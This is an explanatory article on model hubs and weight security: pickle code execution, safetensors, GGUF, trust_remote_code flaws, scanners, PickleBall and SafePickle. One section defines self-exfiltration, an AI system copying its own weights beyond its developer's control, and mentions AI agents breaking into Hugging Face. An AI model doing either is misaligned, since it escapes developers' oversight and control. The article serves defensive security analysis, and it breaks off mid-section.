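# Could a model's weights safely leave a lab through open model hubs?

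## What is a model hub, and what would a safe departure mean?

A model hub is a website that stores AI models and lets anyone publish and download them. The largest is Hugging Face, which hosts about three million models. Companies, university groups and hobbyists upload models, and other people download them, run them, modify them and often upload the modified versions. An upload consists mainly of the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the model's code, are enough to run it. A model is called open-weight if its developer has published its weights for download. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models over the internet.

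Model hubs raise two safety questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether it is safe to download a stranger's files. The other is whether weights that a lab never meant to publish could end up on a hub, since anyone can upload files.

### Weights and repositories

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the output is useful. A model's size is usually measured by how many weights, or "parameters", it has. They store nearly everything the developer spent money to teach the model. The code that does the arithmetic is short by comparison and often already public, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. They can run it without the developer's knowledge, leave out any filter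 the developer would have put between the model and its users, and train it further.

Each model on a hub has a repository, which is a folder with a web page and a history of changes. The weight files take up almost all of its space. A configuration file records the model's shape (how many layers it has and how wide they are) so that the loading program can assemble the weights. The tokenizer holds the rules for cutting text into the short pieces, called tokens, that the model handles as numbers. Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the model's design is too new for the standard software. The model card is a page of text in which the publisher describes the model, its training, its uses and its licence, and this description can be wrong or dishonest.

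### One release, from lab to downloader

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, is a recent example of a large model released through a hub. Moonshot announced it in late October 2026 and released the weights on Hugging Face in the first week of November. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the lab cut hacking data before the release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) described it as a flagship model open to "independent deployment", meaning that anyone with the hardware can run it without going through Moonshot.

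The repository page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and the company's own licence. It labels the weights as safetensors, a file format that holds only numbers and their description, so the weight files contain no code. But the release also includes Python code, and the page has a "custom code" tag. Users can paste a few lines from the page to have a standard program download everything and start the model. Those lines include a setting that means the user agrees to run the repository's code.

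A fair estimate of the download size for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is between 1.4 and 2.8 terabytes. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes if each number takes 16 bits and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 trillion bytes at two bytes each and a quarter of that at half a byte each. The actual size depends on how Moonshot stored the numbers. Nvidia's documentation lists 4-bit weights for the predecessor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro. But the newer model's repository page carries an "8-bit precision" tag, which taken at face value would mean 2.8 terabytes.

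Either way, few people can run it at home. The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at each step, but the ones it needs change between steps, so all of them have to be available. The hub lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible hardware for the predecessor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

Other people then make derivatives, which are models made from another model by further training, merging, compression or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights). *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a third party's attempt to compress K3 to about two and a half bits per number, which by the same arithmetic would bring it under 0.9 terabytes. On 11 November, about a week after K3.1 Pro's weights appeared, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found a hub user advertising a more worrying kind of derivative, an "unrestricted" version of that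 model. Moonshot could not control what that user did next, whatever it had done to limit misuse.

### How big the hub is, and how lopsided

The number of public model repositories on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*. By early September the count had passed three million, and more than 18 million people were using the site. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025.

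Few of these models are downloaded often. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises the hub's own summer report, which found that 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% (about 2.5 million) have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those over 100 billion for 1%, so a release like Kimi's is not typical of what people download.

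Download totals can mislead because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. By March 2026 Chinese open models had about 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American ones 723 million, but these totals depend on what counts as one download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hub's weekly download history since June 2020, uses its own, more precise measure instead of the site's raw counts.

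Downloads are so concentrated that the hub and its users could cover nearly all of them by closely checking the 44,000 most popular repositories. But a single download from any repository is enough for an attacker targeting one victim. It is also enough to cause harm if the weights should never have left a lab.

Derivatives make it harder to tell where a model came from. According to the hub's report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, 151,448 models are derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 from Google's models. New Qwen derivatives appeared at a rate of 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026. A publisher's nationality is no guide to a model's origin, since 华尔街见闻 reports that most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in those months were reworked Chinese models. Some were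 trained further, while others were only compressed or converted for particular chips. Anyone who downloads one of these models relies on at least two publishers and may know the name of only one.

### Who runs the hubs

Hugging Face is a private company that has agreed to be bought by the chipmaker Nvidia, which announced the $12,930,300,000 deal on 3 September 2026. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it.

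Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the target was unchanged and that regulators had yet to clear the deal. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

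Regulators are concerned with competition between chipmakers, but a hub's owner matters for the safety of weights because it decides what the site scans, what it removes, how fast it answers complaints and whether it checks who its publishers are. Hugging Face's owner can't set those rules for other hubs, so a file it refuses can turn up elsewhere. Alibaba runs ModelScope, which is much used in China and linked from Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, and Google's Kaggle also hosts models.

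### Three ways out

Weights can leave a developer in three ways. In a deliberate release, the developer decides to publish them, as Moonshot did. The decision may be unwise, but somebody with the authority to make it made it. In a leak or theft, somebody without that authority, such as an employee, a partner with early access or an intruder, copies the weights or passes them on. A hub may be involved only afterwards, when somebody posts the copied weights there. In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights out of its developer's control.

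Theft by a person and self-exfiltration can be hard to tell apart, since people may use AI agents to steal models. A sensible way to distinguish them is by who initiated the act. If a person directs an agent to steal a model, that is theft by a person, however much of the work the agent did. Not every intrusion by an AI system is self-exfiltration, either. AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself in July 2026, but breaking into a hub does not in itself move the agents' own weights out of a lab.

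All three can look alike on the hub. A repository shows an account name, some files and a model card, and nothing in a weights file shows that its owner agreed to the upload. Unless someone recognises the model and objects, the hub has only the uploader's word that the owner agreed.

### Why a published model stays published

Once a model is on a hub, no one can reliably recall it, whichever of the three ways it left the lab. Each download is a complete working copy that needs no further contact with the hub or the developer. Hugging Face can delete a repository and a developer can withdraw a licence, but neither removes the copies people have already downloaded, and those people can upload them again under another name.

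Even on a single site, removal tends to be partial. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down one creator's modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which the creator had marketed for offensive hacking. Weeks later, the same creator still had another GLM-5.3 derivative on the site with its safeguards removed, along with the unrestricted Kimi. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left others. The episode is evidence about moderation more than recall, because the company may never have tried to remove the rest. Still, it makes a full recall look unlikely, since the hub would have to find every derivative and then every copy elsewhere.

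Few people will store a spare copy of a file that runs to terabytes, so a very large model probably has fewer holders than a small one. This helps only a little, because nobody has a list of the holders and compression makes copies easier to store. A developer considering publication should treat the decision as permanent and do the checking beforehand.

### Four tests for "safely"

"Safe" could mean many things here. Four tests cover what a downloader and a lab each need:

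1. The file is safe to open. Loading the model does not run code that the downloader has not knowingly accepted.
2. The model behaves as described. It does what its card promises and has no hidden behaviour that some particular input sets off.
3. Its origin can be checked. A downloader can find out who made the model and from what, and can confirm that the files are the ones the maker published.
4. Nothing leaves without permission. The weights are public because someone entitled to publish them chose to.

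The first three tests match security researchers' existing worries about the open-model supply chain. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker could swap a model for something malicious, or that a publisher could have trained it on poisoned or restricted data, and that attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses. They propose that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a system that open-source programmers use to vouch for software. A signature directly helps with the third test but does much less for the second, since a publisher can also sign a flawed model.

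A model can pass some tests and fail others. Stolen weights posted unaltered in a harmless file format would open safely and behave exactly as the lab's own product does, but would fail the fourth test. A model that an honest lab publishes in an old format could fail the first test and pass the rest. The first test has to cover the whole repository, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Its weights are in a format without code, but users are asked on its page to accept code that comes with them.

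A model can pass the second test and still endanger the people it is used against. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Such a model passes the test if it does what its card promises. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either, and the company has not made clear which of these models it bans.

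Only the fourth test concerns the lab more than the downloader, and a hub can't apply it well. By the time a file reaches the hub, the weights have already left the lab, so the hub can only refuse to distribute them.

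## Can opening a model file run hidden code?

Opening a model file can run hidden code if the file's format allows it. To share a model, a program writes the Python objects that make it up to a file, following a serialization format, a set of rules that lets another program rebuild them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these formats into two kinds. Data-based formats hold only values in a fixed layout. Code-based formats hold instructions for rebuilding the model, which the downloader's computer carries out when it opens the file. The code-based format that matters most on model hubs is pickle, which comes with Python.

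### Why a pickle file is a program

Python pickles an object by turning it into a list of short instructions, which *PickleFuzzer* (2026) calls a "pickle program". To load the file, Python follows the instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results in a pile called a stack, and each instruction adds something to the pile, takes something off or changes what is there. One instruction might add a number, and a later one might gather several numbers into a list. The item on top at the end is the rebuilt object.

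Most of these instructions are harmless, but some can fetch a function by name from the Python code on the computer, and others can call that function with inputs from the file. Python lets programmers name a function to call when an object of theirs loads, because that may be the easiest way to rebuild the object. For example, a model keeps its weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers, and the easiest way to rebuild a tensor may be to call the library function that made it. But pickle itself doesn't limit which function a file may name, so an attacker can pick one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run with the user's permissions before the user has given the model anything to do, and the model may work normally afterwards.

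*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites discoveries of pickle models on Hugging Face whose hidden code collected details of the victim's machine, stole passwords and keys, or gave the attacker remote control. It reports that almost all the malicious models researchers have found on the site use pickle, and that security researchers have publicised the format's dangers since 2011.

Machine learning developers adopted pickle anyway because most of them write Python, and pickle can save nearly any Python object without extra work. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, saved them with pickle by default. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the risk as acceptable when the field was young but unacceptable once sharing models openly became central to it. By then, many models and libraries depended on pickle.

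Model files can be dangerous even when they stay inside one organisation. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki points to an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who attacked a large training run partly by putting harmful code into saved copies of models.

### Safetensors: finding a number without running anything

Hugging Face released safetensors, the format of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, in September 2022 as a code-free replacement for pickle. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* sets out a layout with three parts:

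1. The first 8 bytes hold a single whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes are the header, written as text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. It lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions.
3. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, one tensor after another.

For example, Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* prints the header entry for one tensor in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The type is F32, so each number takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes. The shape is 768, meaning a single row of 768 numbers. The data starts at position 223,154,176 and ends at 223,157,248. A reader can check that the entry is consistent, since 768 numbers of 4 bytes need 3,072 bytes, which is the distance between the two positions.

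Positions are measured from the end of the header, so the reader has to add the length of everything before that point. Suppose the header is 15,000 bytes long. The reader skips 8 + 15,000 + 223,154,176 = 223,169,184 bytes and copies the next 3,072. To get only the fifth number in the row, it skips another 16 bytes and copies 4. These steps use only lengths and positions, and the reader never looks up or calls a function specified in the file.

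The layout also lets a program learn the size and shape of every tensor without downloading the weights. The program fetches the first 8 bytes over the internet, then the header. Hugging Face uses this method to show information about models on its site.

Besides excluding code, the rules restrict the header's size and the layout of the data. The header can't exceed 100 megabytes, which stops an attacker from overloading a program with an enormous one. Tensors can't overlap, so loading a file should never take more memory than the file's own size. Every byte of the data has to belong to a tensor, which leaves no gaps for anything else. The format is also simple enough for a small program to read. Hugging Face put its library at about 400 lines of code, against 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for scientific data.

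But the library does not check the numbers. A file can contain infinities or the special value for "not a number", either of which could break a model. Ordinary numbers can also make the model behave harmfully, which is a separate problem from code in the file. Different programs may also interpret odd headers differently, such as one that lists the same name twice. The rules forbid duplicate names, but Hugging Face warns that some programs may not enforce this.

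In March 2023 two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week looking for weaknesses in the safetensors library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high. They singled out one medium-severity finding, that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. Somebody could have used this to build a file that was valid in two formats at once, which two programs would read as different models. The rule against gaps is meant to prevent this. The other two medium-severity findings were that calculations of a tensor's size could overflow and that the library had too few tests with hostile input.

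The auditors also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code, though they left the severity undetermined. A converter has to read the old file before writing the new one, so anyone who converts a stranger's pickle file on an ordinary laptop may be taking the risk they wanted to avoid. Downloading a safetensors file made by the publisher, or converting on an isolated machine, is safer.

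The short audit satisfied the format's backers. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), Hugging Face and Stability AI would move towards making safetensors their standard format. By April 2026 it was the default on the hub. That month Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which now holds the trademark and code repository and governs the project. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will not own the format, although two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. Hugging Face and the PyTorch team are also working to let PyTorch itself save models in this format, which would remove one of the main reasons for making new pickles.

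### GGUF and the programs that read it

People who run language models on their own computers often download them as GGUF, a format that appeared in August 2023. Debian's *GGUF*, a copy of the specification, describes a format for programs based on GGML, a library for running models, and for GGML itself. Developers usually build a model in PyTorch or another framework, then convert it to GGUF.

Like safetensors, GGUF describes the tensors first and then gives the raw numbers. Documentation hosted on Mintlify lists the file's contents in order: a fixed marker, a version number, counts of what follows, a set of named facts about the model, the list of tensors and the data. But a GGUF file contains everything a program needs to load the model, including information that a safetensors repository keeps in separate files. A single file is easier for users to handle, but the program that reads it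 has more kinds of content to interpret.

Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in either format. The remaining risk is a flaw in the parser, the program that reads the file. Many programs for local models are written in C or C++, where a program that fails to check a false length in a file can read or write outside the memory it has set aside. In the worst case, an attacker can use such an error to run code. No format can fully prevent this, because the mistake is in the parser. Hugging Face's comparison of formats lists such memory errors in the software for HDF5 and rates them as far less serious than the risk from pickle, where running code is a normal feature.

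A GGUF file often includes a chat template, which is text with blanks and simple rules for arranging a conversation in the layout the model learned in training. Filling in the template means carrying out those rules, so it is also a small program, written in a language meant only for handling text. A hostile template can do little more than change the text that reaches the model if the program reading the file confines it to that job. But if the program gives the template access to ordinary Python functions, opening a model could again run an attacker's code. Users can't easily tell from the file whether the template will be confined, so they depend on the program's developers to confine it and on keeping the program updated.

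### Keras and the trouble with "safe" labels

Keras, another framework for building models, has safer and riskier ways of loading them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies the newer .keras archive as the recommended format, but a model in that format can restore unrestricted code if the user switches off safe mode. Models in the older format, based on HDF5, can also restore unrestricted code. The paper describes code execution as possible "by design" in both cases, so there is little reason to expect a software update to make a stranger's model safe to load in these ways.

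Hugging Face's comparison, however, marks HDF5 as safe. The two judgements probably concern different things. HDF5 is a general data container that does not run anything itself, but Keras can store a model's custom functions in it and rebuild them when it loads the model. A downloader therefore needs to know a file's format, which program will open it, and with which settings. Kellas and colleagues add that TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX also permit operations that attackers could abuse in some settings, though they knew of no real attacks.

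### How much pickle is left?

In the newest measurement, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

That is much lower than the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only recent ones, and old models can stay popular for years. Kellas and colleagues also went by file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected files for which the hub had no valid scan result and found that 580 did not need pickle. The recent figure suggests that most new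 popular models avoid pickle, but it does not show how many older ones people still download.

Downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million a month to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer*. This overstates the exposure, because about 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, where a program can ignore the pickle. Downloads from repositories with only pickle files are a better measure, because people had no safer file to choose there. These repositories made up 21% of the popular ones in Kellas and colleagues' survey and accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

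Further-trained versions of a model can also reintroduce pickle files. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 published their weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found further-trained versions of all three with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. Running the model doesn't require opening that file.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

For models that exist only as pickles, the main protection is to limit what the file can do. PyTorch introduced a restricted loader in version 1.13, in November 2022. It replaces Python's usual pickle loader with one that does not import code named in the file and calls only functions on a short approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild plain tensors. If a file needs anything else, loading stops with an error.

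At first, users had to turn this protection on themselves. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, after warning of the change since version 2.4. Most users got it with the stable release in January 2025, though Kellas and colleagues date the switch to November 2024, which fits the developers' test builds.

The protection itself had a serious flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a model could run an attacker's code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with restricted loading turned on. The entry appeared on 18 April 2025 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0, the first stable version to restrict loading by default, had already fixed the flaw. The flaw therefore exposed people on older versions who had turned the protection on themselves and had good reason to think they were safe.

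Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), published that January, describes a second, later flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory during restricted loading and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it. Restricted loading still needs updates, but it is much safer than ordinary pickle loading because an attacker has to find a bug instead of using a built-in feature of the format.

Restricted loading also rejects many legitimate models. PyTorch's approved list suits models that consist of plain tensors, but some libraries save much more than tensors. Kellas and colleagues were able to inspect 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of those they inspected (15.4%), at least one model needed something outside the list. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

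A user can approve extra functions one by one, but has to work out which are safe. Some libraries avoid this work by turning off PyTorch's default protection. Flair, a library for analysing text, did this because its own models would not load otherwise. Someone who loads a Flair model with the library's standard command may not know that the protection is off.

### PickleBall: a permitted list for each library

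Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reject fewer harmless models. They reasoned that a library's source code shows which functions a genuine model from that library needs. A model made with Flair may need Flair's own functions, but it doesn't need one that runs system commands.

In the first of its two stages, PickleBall reads the library's source code without running it. It starts from the class that defines the model (a class is a blueprint for a kind of object) and looks up the type of each of its parts, then the types of those parts, and so on until it finds nothing new. From this it makes a list of the functions and classes that a file may fetch, and a much shorter list of those it may call. For sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, it allowed files to fetch 1,087 items and call 61. The library's real models fetched only 5 and called 2, so the lists allow more than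 they need to, but they are still far stricter than having no list.

The second stage happens when someone loads a model. PickleBall replaces Python's pickle loader and blocks calls to anything outside the second list. If a file tries to fetch something outside the first list, PickleBall returns an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the placeholder is used. A harmless model can therefore load even if it contains, say, a leftover training record that the first list doesn't cover.

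The team tested PickleBall on 252 models that they took to be benign, from 16 libraries, and on 84 malicious ones. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both stopped all 84 malicious models, but they differed in how many benign models they loaded.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
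| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| All 16 | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the models overall. It loaded less than a third of those from the two versions of YOLO, which finds objects in pictures, partly because those models refer to the same code by inconsistent names. It loaded 182 of the other 189 models, or 96%. It did slightly worse than PyTorch's loader on MeloTTS, which turns text into speech, because two of the MeloTTS models opened another pickle file while running.

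PickleBall is fast enough for practical use. It took a median of 14 seconds to make the lists for a library, a step that needs repeating only when the library changes, and it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. Setting it up took more effort, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before their analysis tool could read it properly.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models calls for some caution, because none of the 84 models was designed to defeat it. Two scanners, which look for signs of harmful code, had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to get past scanners. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do harm by combining functions that the lists allow. Still, a tool that accepts more harmless models probably improves security in practice, since people tend to switch off a protection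 that keeps rejecting files they need.

### Code that comes with the model

A repository's Python code can be dangerous even when its weights files are safe. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that if developers of new model designs did not publish such code, every user would have to write it themselves.

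Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard software for loading language models, is supposed to run such code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to true. The code can then do anything the user's account can do, including reading private files. The lines that users can copy from the page for Kimi K3.1 Pro include this option.

In their count, 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) had custom code. The share was 4.65% on Alibaba's ModelScope. These figures include repositories that only contain a file with one of the usual names, so some may work without the code. The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Only a small share of repositories have custom code, but they include some of the best-known releases, such as DeepSeek-R1.

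Very little of this code is likely to be malicious. An automated check for poor security practice found at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and most were minor. The bigger worry is that an attacker copies a respected model, adds harmful code and uploads the result as an improved version, or takes over a trusted publisher's account. So a user who checked the code before agreeing to run it can't assume that a copy or a later version is equally safe.

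SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported on 4 June that the security company Pluto Security had disclosed a critical flaw in Transformers. A routine command to load a model could run an attacker's code even if the user had set trust_remote_code to false, which is meant to stop a repository's code from running. Safetensors gave no protection because the flaw did not involve the weights file.

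Transformers 5.3.0 and later versions fix the flaw. Sources disagree on which earlier versions had it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0, while Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, starts the range at 4.56.0. Updating is advisable for anyone on an older version, whichever range is right. An article reposted on longform.social dates the release of 5.3.0 to 3 March and describes the fix as silent. If that is right, users who put off the update for three months had no public warning that it fixed a critical flaw.

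Other researchers found similar failures at about the same time. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw in Transformers, in version 5.2.0, that let a repository's code run against the user's wishes. In late July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported three high-severity flaws with the same effect in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Hugging Face had fixed them on 1 May in version 0.38.0 by moving the security check to the step that loads code. Zafran Security, which published the findings, said it had also found a similar flaw in Transformers and that Hugging Face had acknowledged it.

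With this many flaws in a few months, relying on one setting would be unwise. Someone trying an unfamiliar model can choose safetensors, decline to run the repository's code and keep the loading software up to date. They can also load the model on a machine with no passwords or private files and little or no internet access, which limits what malicious code could steal or send out if it did run.

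## How much does scanning on the hub catch?

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and its scanners catch most known pickle-based attacks. They also raise so many false alarms that a warning alone is weak evidence, and they can miss harmful code in an unusual file or outside the weights. Stolen weights in a harmless format would pass, because the scanners look only for harmful code.

### What happens after an upload

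According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every change to a repository triggers a scan, and the result can take a few minutes to appear. A file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. If it has neither, the scan may be waiting, running or broken, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file passed.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes two scans that the company runs itself. One uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program. The other uses PickleScan, which reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions the file would import. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights suspicious names.

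The same documentation warns that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since announced that the scanner can detect harmful code in common pickle-based model files, but the improvement may be small. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that a recent version caught 3.8% of 79 malicious pickle-based files from Hugging Face.

Three security companies add their own results:

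- Protect AI has scanned the hub since October 2024 with a product named Guardian. It covers pickle, Keras and several other formats, and it unpacks compressed files to look inside. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code is for.
- JFrog joined in March 2025. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a different aim, which is to reduce false alarms by analysing the code in a file for signs of harmful use. JFrog also scans configuration files.
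- VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus programs, joined in October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) announced that users would see its verdict beside each file, with a link to a public report.

A flagged file usually stays available. In Hugging Face's test repository, *unsafe-model*, a warning above the file list gives the number of files "scanned as unsafe". The name of the suspicious function appears beside the file, which is still there. Ohayon and colleagues say this leaves the user to decide whether to trust the file. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it, but its documentation calls pickle scanning "not 100% foolproof" and makes users responsible for checking files.

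The partner companies sell automatic blocking. Protect AI offers it to Guardian's customers, and JFrog sells a proxy (a program between a company's computers and the hub) that stops downloads of high-risk models. Hugging Face itself removes malicious repositories, but in the known cases, people found and reported the problem.

Users may also have to choose between conflicting verdicts. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face can mark a model dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, and vice versa. Publishers may also struggle to contest a warning. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, said it was "pretty sure" a warning on its own models was wrong and asked how to appeal. The person who replied was unsure of the procedure and pointed to the documentation, which gives an email address.

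Scanning on other hubs has similar gaps. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI*, Nabeel and Starov (2026) report that the scanners on both Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, a collection of models for Google's TensorFlow framework, miss some harmful uses of TensorFlow's own functions. A model that misuses these functions could steal data or change files when someone loads it or asks it for a prediction. Nabeel and Starov, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argue that researchers have concentrated on pickle and neglected this risk.

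### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

A pickle file usually has to name the functions it needs, so the simplest scanners compare those names with a list. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. It flags any file that names one of them and passes the rest. This works for known attacks, but the list has to include every dangerous function. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, found functions that could run harmful code but were missing from the list used by PickleScan, a different scanner.

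A scanner can instead use a list of permitted functions and flag every file that names anything else. This should miss fewer attacks than a list of banned functions, but it also flags harmless models that need a function nobody has added. PickleScan combines both kinds of list.

Results for Fickling, a scanner that uses a permitted list, depend heavily on the list and the test. Its developer, Trail of Bits, reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues found that it caught 57% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless ones. In a third test, by Qin and colleagues, it caught nearly all the malicious files but also flagged 99.5% of the harmless ones.

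Different settings probably explain much of the gap between the first and third results. Trail of Bits tested a list written for machine learning models, while Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list, which permits only a few functions built into Python. Trail of Bits also made its malicious files by adding harmful code to the harmless ones, so its test provides little evidence about attacks built in other ways.

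Even a perfect list can't classify every file correctly, because the same function may be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. A common example is getattr, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. YOLO models use it to fetch their own image-processing function, but an attacker could use it to fetch a function that runs commands. A scanner that checks only function names has to flag both files or pass both.

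### SafePickle: learning from the mix of instructions

SafePickle ignores the names and counts how often each kind of instruction appears in a pickle file, then converts the counts into percentages. Pickle has 68 kinds of instruction, so every file becomes a short row of numbers, however large the model is. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, uses these numbers to label the file harmless or malicious.

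Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious. They labeled each file by translating its instructions into ordinary Python code and inspecting the result. Their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones.

These percentages are based on few files. They are consistent with a test on one fifth of the collection, in which the classifier would have caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. One more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six percentage points.

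The classifier did worse on harmless files from a different collection. When the team trained it on their own collection and tested it on the models that Kellas and colleagues had gathered for PickleBall, the restricted loader, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. It had probably learned what harmless files look like in the team's collection, and many of those in the PickleBall collection had a different mix of instructions.

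The paper still gives SafePickle a higher combined score than PickleBall on those files. But PickleBall did better on both counts, stopping every malicious file and rejecting only about 20% of the harmless ones. SafePickle's advantage is that nobody has to prepare a list for each library.

SafePickle also caught all nine files that the team had recreated from an earlier study of scanner failures, and all five in a small set of real malicious files. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of those five. SafePickle takes less than a thousandth of a second per file, compared with about 0.17 seconds for PickleScan, so a hub could easily run it on every file as a first check. But if its false alarm rate is anywhere near 39%, the hub would need to follow it with a more precise check.

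### DITTO: working out what a file would do

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to examine how a file uses the functions it fetches. It works in three steps:

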